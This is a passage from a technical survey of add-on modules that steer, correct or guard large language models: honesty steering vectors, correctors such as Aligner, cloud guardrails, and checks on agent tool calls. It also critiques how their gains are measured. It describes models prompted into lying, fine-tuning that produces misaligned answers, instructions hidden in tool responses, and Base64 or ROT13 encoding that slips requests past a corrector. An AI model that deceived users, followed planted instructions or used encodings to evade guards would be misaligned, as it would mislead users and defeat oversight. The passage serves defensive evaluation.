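- Mirror steering reflects tokens below the boundary to the other side, by adding $2\alpha(m-\rho)\hat v$ to the hidden state.

For example, with a boundary at 2 and an $\alpha$ of 1, mirror steering moves a token from −1 to 5 but moves a borderline token only from 1.9 to 2.1.

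The table gives results on 112 new scenarios with the dishonest system prompt, except for the first row, which shows the unsteered models with an honest prompt. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored honesty and coherence (fluency, grammar and structure) from 0 to 100.

| | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
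| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

Steering recovered much of the lost honesty but lowered coherence by 5 to 7 points on Llama and 1 to 2 on Qwen. This drop is partly a design choice, because Herbster and colleagues picked the layer and strength that gave the most honesty while keeping at least 90% of the original coherence. An honest system prompt worked much better than steering, so a developer who controls the prompt should fix it first. Steering is more useful when someone else wrote the prompt or when the problem comes from the model's training.

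The coherence score does not capture all of the damage. On Llama, fixed steering lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points, target steering by about 16, and mirror steering by only about 3. Many ordinary tokens in Llama fell below the honesty boundary, so target steering moved them a long way even though nothing was wrong with them. On Qwen, target steering reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. Fixed steering also led to the most repetition in longer conversations.

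The honesty direction worked outside the scenarios used to find it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, target steering raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% and Qwen's from 63.2% to 78.4%. Herbster and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Applying the original Llama's honesty direction to this version raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, but only reduced its general rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%, compared with zero for the original model.

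Steering added no measurable delay because it performs a few simple operations at just one of dozens of layers. It worked much better when applied to the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer's tokens, Llama scored just 38 to 42 for honesty.

### Which methods carry over to a new model

Proxy-tuning comes closest to being model-agnostic. Its two small models don't need retraining for a new upstream model with the same vocabulary, and ByteSampler extends this to most other open-weight models. BlendIn also needs no training and can mix models from different families by using the tokens they share. But Gan and colleagues found that the overlap between two models' likely tokens didn't predict how well they would work together, so a developer has to test each new pair.

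Sparse steering can transfer between models in the same family. Hu and colleagues trained their value models on existing collections of answers and used each one for both the pretrained-only and instruct versions of a model. They also successfully guided Qwen3-14B with a 4-billion-parameter value model. But they trained separate value models for Qwen and Llama and didn't test one family's value model on the other.

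Activation steering is model-specific. A direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside the model it came from, although it can still work after that model is fine-tuned. The best layer was the 26th of 80 in Llama and the 32nd of 64 in Qwen, so a new model needs its own direction and a new search for the right layer and strength. The same procedure can be used on each model, though, and writing 50 scenarios takes little effort.

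## Running modules in a product: delay, streaming, tool calls and combinations

A module can improve answers in a test and still be unsuitable for a product, because users wait for it and the developer pays for it on every request. The delay depends mostly on where the module is placed in the system, and the cost depends mostly on how many tokens the large model has to write.

### Delay and cost for one answer

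In this example, the request has 100 tokens and the answer has 500. The upstream model is Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the module is a small model priced the same as Claude Haiku 5.5. LMMarketCap's *Anthropic API Pricing* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It lists Sonnet 5.5 batch jobs at $1 and $5, half the standard rate, so the standard prices should be $2 and $10. Cached input on Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10, which is 5% of the normal input price and also implies $2.

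We assume that the upstream model writes 100 tokens per second, the module writes 200, and each call takes half a second to produce its first token. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about 91 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5. Speeds vary more among small models. In March 2026, AI Driven Office's *AI Model Comparison* listed 88 tokens per second for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 318 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

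The rewriter produces a 150-token request. The corrector, like the one by Ji and colleagues, writes the whole answer again. The selector reads all the candidates and scores them in half a second.

| System | First word | Whole answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model alone | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | $5.20 |
| With a rewriter | 1.75 s | 6.75 s | $5.39 |
| With a corrector | 6.0 s | 8.5 s | $5.51 |
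| Four parallel samples and a selector | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | $21.04 |
| Sixteen parallel samples and a selector | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | $84.16 |

The rewriter adds 1.25 seconds to each answer and 19 cents per 1,000 answers. Rewritten requests also often lead to longer answers. An extra 200 tokens per answer would add two seconds to each answer and $2.00 per 1,000 answers, more than ten times the rewriter's direct cost.

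The corrector is also cheap, at 31 cents, but it makes the user wait six seconds for the first word instead of half a second. If the upstream model corrected its own answers, the whole answer would take 11 seconds and 1,000 answers would cost $11.40.

With a selector, increasing the number of samples $N$ raises the price far more than the delay. The delay grows a little because the system has to wait for the slowest of the $N$ answers.

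If the upstream model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the answer alone takes 15.5 seconds and costs $15.20 per 1,000 requests. Few users would notice another 1.25 seconds for the rewriter, but drawing four samples would cost about $61 per 1,000 requests.

A gate can spare most users the corrector's delay. Cloudflare estimates that a check with the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B adds about 500 milliseconds per request. If the gate flags 11.6% of answers, as in the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the average added delay is 0.5 + 0.116 × 3.0 = 0.85 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds if every answer goes to the corrector. However, nobody can start reading until the gate has checked the complete answer.

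### Modules for rent

Developers can use ready-made versions of these components. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, checks requests and answers for problems such as harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can also use the service with models hosted elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a set of checks that run in parallel on each request. If one finds a violation, the user gets a preset message and the customer pays only for the checks. Otherwise, the guardrail checks the model's answer and either passes it, replaces it with the preset message, or delivers it with personal data masked. Masking is the only kind of correction in this sequence. AWS automatically updates the models behind the checks, so a guardrail's behavior can change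 even if the customer has changed nothing, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

Microsoft's Azure offers a corrector for answers that should agree with a source document. katelynrothney's *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024) announced it as a preview on a Microsoft blog, and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* still labels it as one. The developer submits the answer along with the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, the patient's name is Kevin in the answer but Jane in the source, and the service returns the sentence with Jane. Microsoft has optimized the service only for English.

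This corrector needs far less knowledge than Aligner because it is given the facts, but it can only be as accurate as its source. In another of Microsoft's examples, the service changes an interest rate from 5% to 4.5% to match a source dated July 2024. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the service would have replaced a correct answer with an outdated one. Microsoft therefore tells developers to use the most recent sources in fields like finance.

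### Streaming

Most chat products stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing. A product can't do this if its corrector needs the complete answer first. If the product streams the draft and replaces it with the correction later, the user has already read the text that the corrector was supposed to remove.

Cloud filters face a milder form of the same problem. By default, Bedrock checks each chunk of text before releasing it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) describes a setting that runs a check every 50 characters unless the developer chooses a longer interval. At about four and a half characters per token, a 500-token answer would need 45 checks. If a check covered only those eight or nine words, it could catch a slur but could hardly recognize bad medical advice. An interval of 1,000 characters would require only three checks, but the user would wait more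 than two seconds for each chunk.

Both providers also have an asynchronous mode, which shows the text at once and checks it in the background. This mode can't mask personal data on AWS, since the user may have seen it already, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Azure guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending passage, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Microsoft recommends that the application remove the text from the screen after the warning. It also warns that text flagged late as copyrighted might lose the protection of its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

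A corrector can also work one sentence at a time, as Stream Aligner does. Suppose the 500-token answer has 25 sentences of 20 tokens each. The first corrected word then appears after 1.2 seconds instead of 6.0. But each correction takes 0.6 seconds, three times as long as the upstream model takes to write the sentence. If the corrector finishes each sentence before starting on the next, the last sentence arrives after 15.7 seconds, much later than with a single correction at the end. Running the corrections in parallel brings this down to 6.1 seconds, but then the corrector has to work without its corrected versions of the preceding sentences. The corrector's cost also rises from 31 cents to $1.15 per 1,000 answers, because it reads the growing text 25 times. A corrector on the developer's own hardware could avoid much of the rereading and the half-second overhead.

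Correcting one sentence at a time also makes the corrections worse. A sentence-level corrector can't move a warning from the end of an answer to the beginning, shorten an answer that turns out too long, or retract an early figure that a later sentence shows to be wrong. And unless the upstream model continues from the corrected text, which requires prefilling, its later sentences may refer to things the user never saw.

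### The conversation history

A chat application normally sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. A developer who adds a corrector has to decide whether that history contains the model's original answers or the corrected ones.

In the Aligner example of the angry parent, the corrector replaced advice to take away the daughter's tablet with advice to have an open conversation. Suppose the parent then asks how to start that conversation. If the history contains the original answer instead of the corrected one, the model may well misinterpret the question, because its only earlier advice there is about the tablet. A user can also ask the model to repeat its last answer word for word, and the corrector then has to catch the same problem again.

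Storing the corrected answer avoids both difficulties, because the user and the model then work from the same record. But the model also treats the corrector's mistakes as its own earlier statements. If the corrector changed a correct dose into a wrong one, the next calculation will start from the wrong dose. A reasoning model may also reread reasoning that led to a different answer from the one in the history. The corrected version is still usually the better choice, because the user's next question will be about the text they read. The developer can keep the original in a separate log.

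The application should make the change before the next turn and then leave it alone. With Claude Fable 5.2, a later change can cause an error. Later changes also cost money with any provider that discounts cached input, because the cache covers only the unchanged beginning of the input. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading 10,000 tokens of history costs a tenth of a cent from the cache and two cents without it. A module that writes a new system prompt every turn would lose this discount each time.

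The same concern applies to text from outside sources. Microsoft runs one of its checks on a tool's response before it enters the agent's memory, so that instructions hidden in a web page, for example, don't stay in the history and influence later steps.

### Checking actions before they happen

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It proposes a call, such as "send_email" with a recipient and a message, and the application carries it out. By the time the agent writes its final answer, the application has already sent the email. A corrector that edits the answer could at most change the sentence reporting the email, and if it removed that sentence, the user wouldn't know the email had been sent.

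The check therefore has to run after the model proposes a tool call and before the call is executed. Azure's Task Adherence does this by reading the conversation, the list of available tools and the planned call, then reporting whether the call fits the request. In one example from Microsoft, a user asks an agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent writes it and prepares to send it. The service flags the call because the user asked only for the text. The application can then block the call or ask the user.

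A blocked agent can also try again. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. The guard returns its objection to the agent, which proposes another action from the same state. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent decides whether to refuse the task or revise the call, and the guard checks the revised call as well. These systems split the corrector's job between the module, which finds the fault, and the upstream model, which knows more about the task and fixes it.

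*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. The researchers had tampered with the tools' responses in 182 of them, for example by inserting errors or hostile instructions. Three checks ran at the same time before each step: one for wrong or missing arguments, one for required tools that the agent had skipped, and one for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any check failed, the agent received feedback and could retry twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person. For four of the six upstream models, the table compares the gains from these checks with those from adding safety instructions to the system prompt, in percentage points of scenarios handled correctly.

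| Upstream model | Safety instructions | Checks before tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The checks worked better than the instructions on all six models. With Claude Opus 4.5, they fixed 30 of the 151 scenarios the model had failed and made it fail only 2 of the 429 it had passed, a net gain of 28 scenarios, or 4.8 points. The table's figure of 5.7 may be higher because it averages across the six areas.

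Four in five failures remained, though, and the test was favorable to the checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran all three checks and judged the results, so the checks and the judge probably applied some of the same standards for a correct call. The judge's verdicts did match those of human annotators in 56 of 60 cases. Some of the 30 repaired scenarios might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the checks. Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as not calling a required tool, so the results are better evidence about reliability than about preventing harm.

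Written rules can replace the judgment of a second model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses the policies of an online shop, an airline and a telephone company in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every applicable requirement, no prohibition applies, and all the necessary data is available. It takes its facts from the company's database and its own records, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed to a payment has no effect, though the note might mislead a model that checks calls by reading the conversation.

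Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters made at least 33 forbidden calls without the system and none with it. The models completed 72.7% of their tasks without the system and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation. When it also explained which rule a call had broken, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the system. The explanations also reduced futile repetition, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719.

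On a second benchmark, which tests attacks on agents, the system cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But Sankar and colleagues had given the agents almost no permission to change anything, and success on legitimate tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telephone tasks, which rarely require changes, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

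With the guard, attacks that caused harm through the text of the answer succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without it. An agent that gives advice and takes actions therefore needs checks on both.

Delays and false alarms from these checks add up over a long task. Microsoft puts the delay at 50 to 100 milliseconds per check. A task with 20 tool calls needs 42 checks if the system examines the request, every call, every response and the final answer. Those checks add about 2 to 4 seconds, or 21 seconds at Cloudflare's 500 milliseconds per check. If each check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 34% of such tasks will have at least one. This is a good reason to return feedback to the agent instead of stopping it. According to Microsoft, its guardrails for agents can block but can't just add a warning label, and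 a blocked tool call halts the agent until the user writes again.

A developer can also run fewer checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces a service that lets the developer choose the checks for each step. For instance, a developer could have an agent check for hidden instructions only in tool responses from outside the company. The service returns scores and leaves the decision to the application.

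### Combining modules

Existing toolkits already combine several modules. As *guardscope* (2026) describes, NeMo Guardrails checks inputs, outputs and actions, while LlamaFirewall combines a detector of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) with a check on the agent's goal and a scanner for insecure code. Adding the modules from earlier sections gives a sensible default order:

1. A gate reads the user's original request.
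2. A rewriter improves it.
3. The upstream model writes one or more answers, with a check before every tool call.
4. A selector picks an answer.
5. A corrector revises it.
6. A last check reads the text that the user will receive.

The first gate should come before the rewriter because a rewriter can hide what the user wanted. BPO turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about preventing theft, and a gate placed after it would have let the new question through. The last check has to come after every module that writes text, since any of them can introduce a new problem.

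The selector and the corrector can run in either order. With four samples and the prices above, correcting all four before selecting costs only 93 cents more per 1,000 answers than correcting just the winner, because generating the samples makes up most of the cost. Correcting first lets the selector reject a bad correction, especially if the uncorrected drafts remain among the candidates. The whole answer takes 9 seconds in either order, but correcting last lets the user start reading after 6.5 seconds.

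Modules can also undo each other's changes. P-Aligner turned a question about who sang lead for Aerosmith into a request for more information about the singer. A corrector that compares the resulting paragraph with the original question could reasonably cut it back to the name, and the developer would have paid for both changes. The simulation by Ngweta and colleagues showed that correctors with conflicting aims can also undo each other's changes.

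Sometimes the order in which modules run determines whether the result is acceptable. Azure's correction changes the patient's name from Kevin to Jane. A personal-data filter that runs afterwards would mask the name, making the correction unnecessary but protecting the patient's privacy. If the filter runs first, the correction may add the patient's name back from the source document.

Settings can also conflict. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building agents, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, a model has a violence filter on requests and answers, its agent has a filter set to a different level, and only the agent's setting applies. A developer who expects the two to add up may end up with less protection than the model had alone. Checks on tool calls also work only with certain tools, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation.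 Before launch, the developer should therefore test each tool in the finished product with a call that the system ought to block.

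## How gains across many models are measured

To show that one module works with many upstream models, researchers compare each model with and without the module and average the net win rates. Cheng and colleagues tested BPO this way on five models behind APIs. GPT-4's average gain was 10.1 points, but most of it came from a single test set.

Comparing each model's answers with and without the module prevents a strong upstream model from making a weak module look effective. But the resulting gains aren't directly comparable across models. A slight improvement and a large one both count as one win, so a net gain of 30 points on a weak model and 10 on a strong one doesn't mean that the weak model's answers improved three times as much. The weak model with the module may also still be far worse than the strong model without it.

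### Aligner on eleven models

Ji and colleagues ran one of the widest tests of this kind. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Aligner's net gains in percentage points, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and the average length of each model's answers before and after correction. It also marks the models whose answers were in the corrector's training data.

| Upstream model | In training data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Answer length |
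|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | +17.5 | +26.9 | 80 → 128 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | +8.9 | +8.2 | 68 → 92 |
| Claude 2 | no | +63.9 | +36.2 | 26 → 90 |
| Beaver-7B | no | +15.4 | +9.0 | 121 → 101 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | yes | +7.1 | +14.8 | 269 → 202 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | yes | +17.8 | +19.5 | 263 → 193 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | no | −0.7 | +3.3 | 286 → 210 |
| Alpaca-7B | yes | +36.6 | +58.9 | 67 → 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | yes | +19.2 | +22.6 | 164 → 161 |
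| Vicuna-13B | yes | +29.8 | +17.8 | 148 → 152 |
| Vicuna-33B | yes | +25.0 | +44.8 | 109 → 103 |

The average gains across the eleven models are 21.9 points for helpfulness and 23.8 for harmlessness. The same paper also gives this corrector's helpfulness gain as 68.9%, more than three times as much. The two helpfulness figures differ because they average different columns of the paper's main table. The 21.9 figure averages the mean helpfulness gains on BeaverTails (27.6 points) and HarmfulQA (16.1 points). The 68.9 figure averages the mean gains on empathy (82.5 points), tested on messages in which users describe something that made them angry, proud or sad, and on summaries of dialogues (55.2 points). GPT-4 has two figures for the same reason, but they are almost equal, at 17.0% and 17.5%. If GPT-4 gained only 17 points on empathy and summaries, the other ten models must have gained an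 average of 74.

The 21.9-point gain in helpfulness mostly measures how much more usefully Aligner responds to requests that a model should handle with care. BeaverTails has 700 test prompts in 14 categories of harm, and the HarmfulQA test uses 700 harmful questions. The gain provides little evidence about helpfulness on everyday requests, such as those for recipes, spreadsheets or holiday plans.

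Removing Claude 2 lowers the mean helpfulness gain from 21.9 to 17.7 points. The four open models that already had safety training (Beaver and the three Llama 2 chat models) gained an average of only 9.9 points. Llama2-70B-Chat gained 5.2 points on BeaverTails but lost 6.6 on HarmfulQA. With 700 requests per set, the standard error of the average of these two changes is at most 2.7 points, so that average is indistinguishable from zero.

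The eleven models also provide less evidence than eleven independent models would, because all eight open models descend from Meta's Llama series and six of the eleven supplied answers for the training data. Those six gained an average of 22.6 points in helpfulness and 29.7 in harmlessness. The other five gained an average of 21.0 and 16.7, but their helpfulness gain drops to 10.3 without Claude 2. The results for models that supplied no training answers are the relevant ones for a developer with a new upstream model.

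Gains on individual models can depend heavily on which corrector is attached. In the first version of the paper, the 13-billion-parameter Aligner improved Alpaca-7B's helpfulness by 6.0 points, compared with about 36.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger corrector did better on GPT-4, gaining 29.5 points. Sampling error is much too small to explain the 30-point difference on Alpaca, so a result for one model and one corrector shouldn't be treated as a stable property of either.

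### GPT-4 as author and judge

GPT-4 wrote many of Aligner's training corrections and also did much of the judging, so a corrector that learned GPT-4's style could win comparisons on style alone.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how large this effect can be. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained-only model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones, which Li and colleagues call students, against each other. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the leakage score for two models is

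$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

The score would be 24%, for example, if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gave that student 38%. The actual scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero, so the bias is common but not universal.

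Several of the conditions that made leakage worse apply to Aligner. Supervised fine-tuning, which Aligner uses, gave a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for DPO. Small students tended to show more leakage than large ones, and the score rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, with no safe threshold. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. When another model paraphrased the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

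Leakage would affect Aligner's eleven results unevenly. A judge biased toward GPT-4's style would favor the corrected answer when the upstream model is Alpaca or Claude 2. When the upstream model is GPT-4, the original answer is also in that style, so that bias could count against the correction. GPT-4's gain of 17.5 points is therefore harder to explain by leakage than Claude 2's gain of 63.9.

### Forced choices and longer answers

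Ji and colleagues discouraged ties by telling GPT-4, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, to make "as many determinations as possible that they are not equal". Suppose a module improves 20 of 100 answers, worsens 10 and leaves 70 about as good as before. A judge free to call ties should report a net gain of 10 points. If the instructions make it pick a winner in 50 of the 70 even pairs, and it picks the corrected answer in 30 of those, the result is 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, which doubles the net gain to 20 points although the answers are the same. If the judge had split the 50 pairs evenly, the net gain would have stayed at 10, so forcing choices doesn't create a bias but lets even a small existing one affect many more comparisons.

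Length is a likely source of such a bias. The average length of Claude 2's answers grew from 26 to 90, and Claude 2 had by far the largest gain in helpfulness. The original answers were probably mostly refusals, given how short they were, and Aligner may have improved them by explaining the refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. A judge could also have rewarded the extra text itself.

Longer answers can't explain the whole result. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers shrank by about a quarter and Llama2-13B-Chat's by slightly more, yet Llama2-13B-Chat gained 17.8 points in helpfulness. Across the eleven models, the correlation between the gain in helpfulness and the logarithm of the growth in length is 0.75, but it falls to 0.23 without Claude 2. GPT-4 was also instructed to watch for verbose and redundant answers when judging helpfulness.

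Some replies can still get worse even when the average improves. One user, proud of a new shelf, wrote only that they had put it together from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered help with stability or durability. Aligner-13B copied the first half of this reply, then added a rambling closing sentence about encouragement, lending an ear and people who don't know how to achieve what they want. The result is much longer than the original, and most readers would probably find it worse.

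### What the human ratings cover

Ji and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones, using the 2-billion-parameter Aligner on four upstream models. The table shows the net gains, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4 and by humans.

| Upstream model | Helpfulness: GPT-4 / people | Harmlessness: GPT-4 / people | Honesty: GPT-4 / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.5 / 14.0 | 29.2 / 25.4 | 0.9 / 1.1 |
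| Llama2-70B-Chat | 21.3 / 23.4 | 7.2 / 6.3 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Alpaca-7B | 22.6 / 23.5 | 65.3 / 62.2 | 11.3 / 11.5 |
| Beaver-7B | 7.8 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 8.1 | 6.4 / 7.8 |

The largest difference is 3.8 points, which is good evidence that the gains don't exist only in GPT-4's judgment. For three of the four models, the gain in helpfulness was slightly larger when people judged it than when GPT-4 did.

However, the check leaves out the most doubtful results. It doesn't include Claude 2, and its listed datasets don't include the empathy messages, which produced the largest gains. GPT-4's helpfulness and harmlessness figures are also identical to the 2-billion-parameter corrector's HarmfulQA results in the main table, so these comparisons probably cover only harmful questions.

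It is also unclear how independent the human ratings were. Ji and colleagues describe this comparison as double-blind, but in their general procedure GPT-4 judged first and explained its reasoning, and annotators then verified its verdict. People who have just read a plausible explanation are more likely to agree with it. The reported agreement rates, between 80% and 85%, are among annotators, quality inspectors and the research team, so they don't measure how often people agreed with GPT-4.

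In a separate test on the general instructions of AlpacaEval 2, Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected score from 55.0% to 58.3%, which is more direct evidence against the objection about length. The improvement is modest, but the upstream model was strong and the requests were mostly harmless. The judge was again a GPT-4 model, so the concern about shared style remains.

### IBM's comparison of five correctors

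A module's developers usually choose its tests. The August 2025 comparison by Azmat and colleagues at IBM is useful because it used the same tests to evaluate correctors from several teams, although one of the correctors was IBM's own.

Three of the correctors were trained to correct answers: the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, the 7-billion-parameter ethical-aligner from Ngweta and colleagues, and IBM's 2-billion-parameter granite-aligner. The other two were ordinary chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted to do the same. All five corrected answers from three pretrained-only models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-8B.

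Azmat and colleagues used two panels of three judges, one of chat models and one of reward models, and took the majority verdict of each. The chat models, two Llama models and a Mixtral model, decided which answer was free of harmful content. The reward models scored both answers, and the higher score won. The table shows how often the corrected answer beat the original, averaged over the three upstream models, with the chat-model panel's figure first.

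| Corrector | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails | RewardBench 2 | SafeRLHF | XSTest | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 99.5 / 94.9 | 99.6 / 98.7 | 99.5 / 92.5 | 99.6 / 99.0 | 99.6 / 97.7 | 98.5 / 96.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.2 / 75.3 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 96.6 / 77.1 | 98.7 / 96.8 | 96.7 / 89.5 | 97.7 / 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.4 / 86.3 | 93.0 / 92.1 | 93.1 / 78.4 | 91.6 / 90.2 | 91.5 / 89.6 | 89.8 / 88.1 |
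| Aligner | 89.0 / 79.4 | 95.0 / 92.9 | 89.2 / 73.3 | 94.7 / 94.7 | 93.4 / 89.1 | 91.1 / 89.9 |
| ethical-aligner | 33.2 / 16.7 | 63.3 / 48.4 | 34.9 / 22.5 | 61.4 / 51.4 | 50.4 / 39.6 | 51.0 / 39.4 |

Most of these win rates are very high because the competing answers were weak. A pretrained-only model may ramble, repeat the question or answer a dangerous request directly, and a plain refusal would beat many such answers on harmlessness. On TruthfulQA, the chat-model panel judged harm, not truth, so a win there doesn't mean the corrector fixed a misconception.

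The two panels differed most on TruthfulQA and RewardBench 2, where many of the prompts are ordinary questions. Aligner's win rate on RewardBench 2 was 89% with the chat-model panel and 73% with the reward models. The ranking also changed on TruthfulQA, where Llama beat Mistral by about 1 point with the chat-model panel but lost by 11 with the reward models. Two of the three chat-model judges were Llama models, which may have helped Llama, though the panels also applied different criteria.

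Agreement within the panels was weak. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.28 for the chat-model panel and 0.43 for the reward models. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. But alpha is hard to interpret for a single corrector because it compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance. If three judges each prefer the corrected answer 98% of the time and their exceptions are unrelated, any two of them will agree on about 96% of the pairs, yet alpha will be about zero. On TruthfulQA answers from Llama-3-8B, granite-aligner won 100% of the majority verdicts, but alpha was −0.01. Azmat and colleagues suggest that judges agree more when the answers contain harm, but alpha's adjustment for chance could produce the same pattern.

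### Which answers the win rate counts

Ethical-aligner did badly partly because it rewrote almost everything. The XSTest set used in this test contains 446 existing answers, according to *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the set. IBM's detection rates are consistent only if 78 of these answers are harmful and 368 are safe, the reverse of the printed labels. On that basis, ethical-aligner flagged 77 of the harmful answers and 363 of the safe ones. Aligner flagged 70 harmful and 82 safe answers by one of IBM's measures of similarity between input and output, and granite-aligner flagged 61 harmful and 6 safe answers. IBM tested ethical-aligner without the inspector that Ngweta and colleagues had paired with it.

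Granite-aligner first decides whether an answer is harmful and corrects only those it flags, and its win rate seems to leave out the rest. On the XSTest prompts, every win rate for Aligner and ethical-aligner corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 446 (45.07%, for instance, is 201 wins), but five of granite-aligner's six rates don't. Its two rates for Mistral-7B, 99.67% and 97.37%, match 303 and 296 wins out of 304. Some of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rates don't fit 446 either, so answers may be missing for other reasons. Still, granite-aligner's Mistral-7B rates are what one would expect if it had flagged 304 of the 446 answers and the calculation had ignored the other 142.

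If those 142 answers went to users unchanged, the 303 wins would make up 68% of all answers, compared with the published rate of 99.67%. This would not necessarily make granite-aligner worse, since many of the unchanged answers may have been fine. But the published rate doesn't measure how many harmful answers granite-aligner left unchanged. In IBM's detection tests, it missed 33% of the harmful answers on BeaverTails and 22% on XSTest.

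The table gives scores on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 forbidden requests, where 0 is completely safe and 1 is maximally harmful. The row for four examples shows the mean of IBM's scores in six harm categories, because two of the printed overall scores don't match the category scores.

| System | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Granite-3.3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only model | 0.305 | 0.390 | 0.446 |
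| With Aligner | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| With ethical-aligner | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| With granite-aligner | 0.113 | 0.142 | 0.212 |
| With four examples in the prompt | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Maker's instruct version | 0.020 | 0.665 | 0.025 |

Granite-aligner had the best win rates but left the most harm of the three trained correctors. When the requests were encoded in Base64 or ROT13, simple ways of disguising text, its scores were identical to the uncorrected model's in five of six cases, so it probably didn't flag the answers. Ethical-aligner, which had the lowest win rate, did fairly well here because it rewrote nearly every answer.

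The last two rows give the more important comparison for a developer. For two of the three models, putting four examples in the prompt produced safer output than the best corrector, and so did using the instruct version. Mistral's instruct version was much less safe than its pretrained-only model, so a corrector might have helped there, but the table doesn't include that combination.

IBM also measured delay and memory on an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics card. For a batch of 16 prompts, granite-aligner took 11 to 14 seconds on average and needed about 13 gigabytes. The other four took 18 to 27 seconds and needed 32 to 39 gigabytes. Each is about four times granite-aligner's size, so the results mostly show the benefit of a small corrector, not of IBM's training method.

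### What judge models prefer

Azmat and colleagues used panels to reduce the influence of any one judge. A panel cancels out errors that its judges make independently, but it can amplify a preference they share. Suppose three judges each independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The majority will pick it 65% of the time, so the longer answer's net win rate rises from 20 points with a single judge to 30 with the panel.

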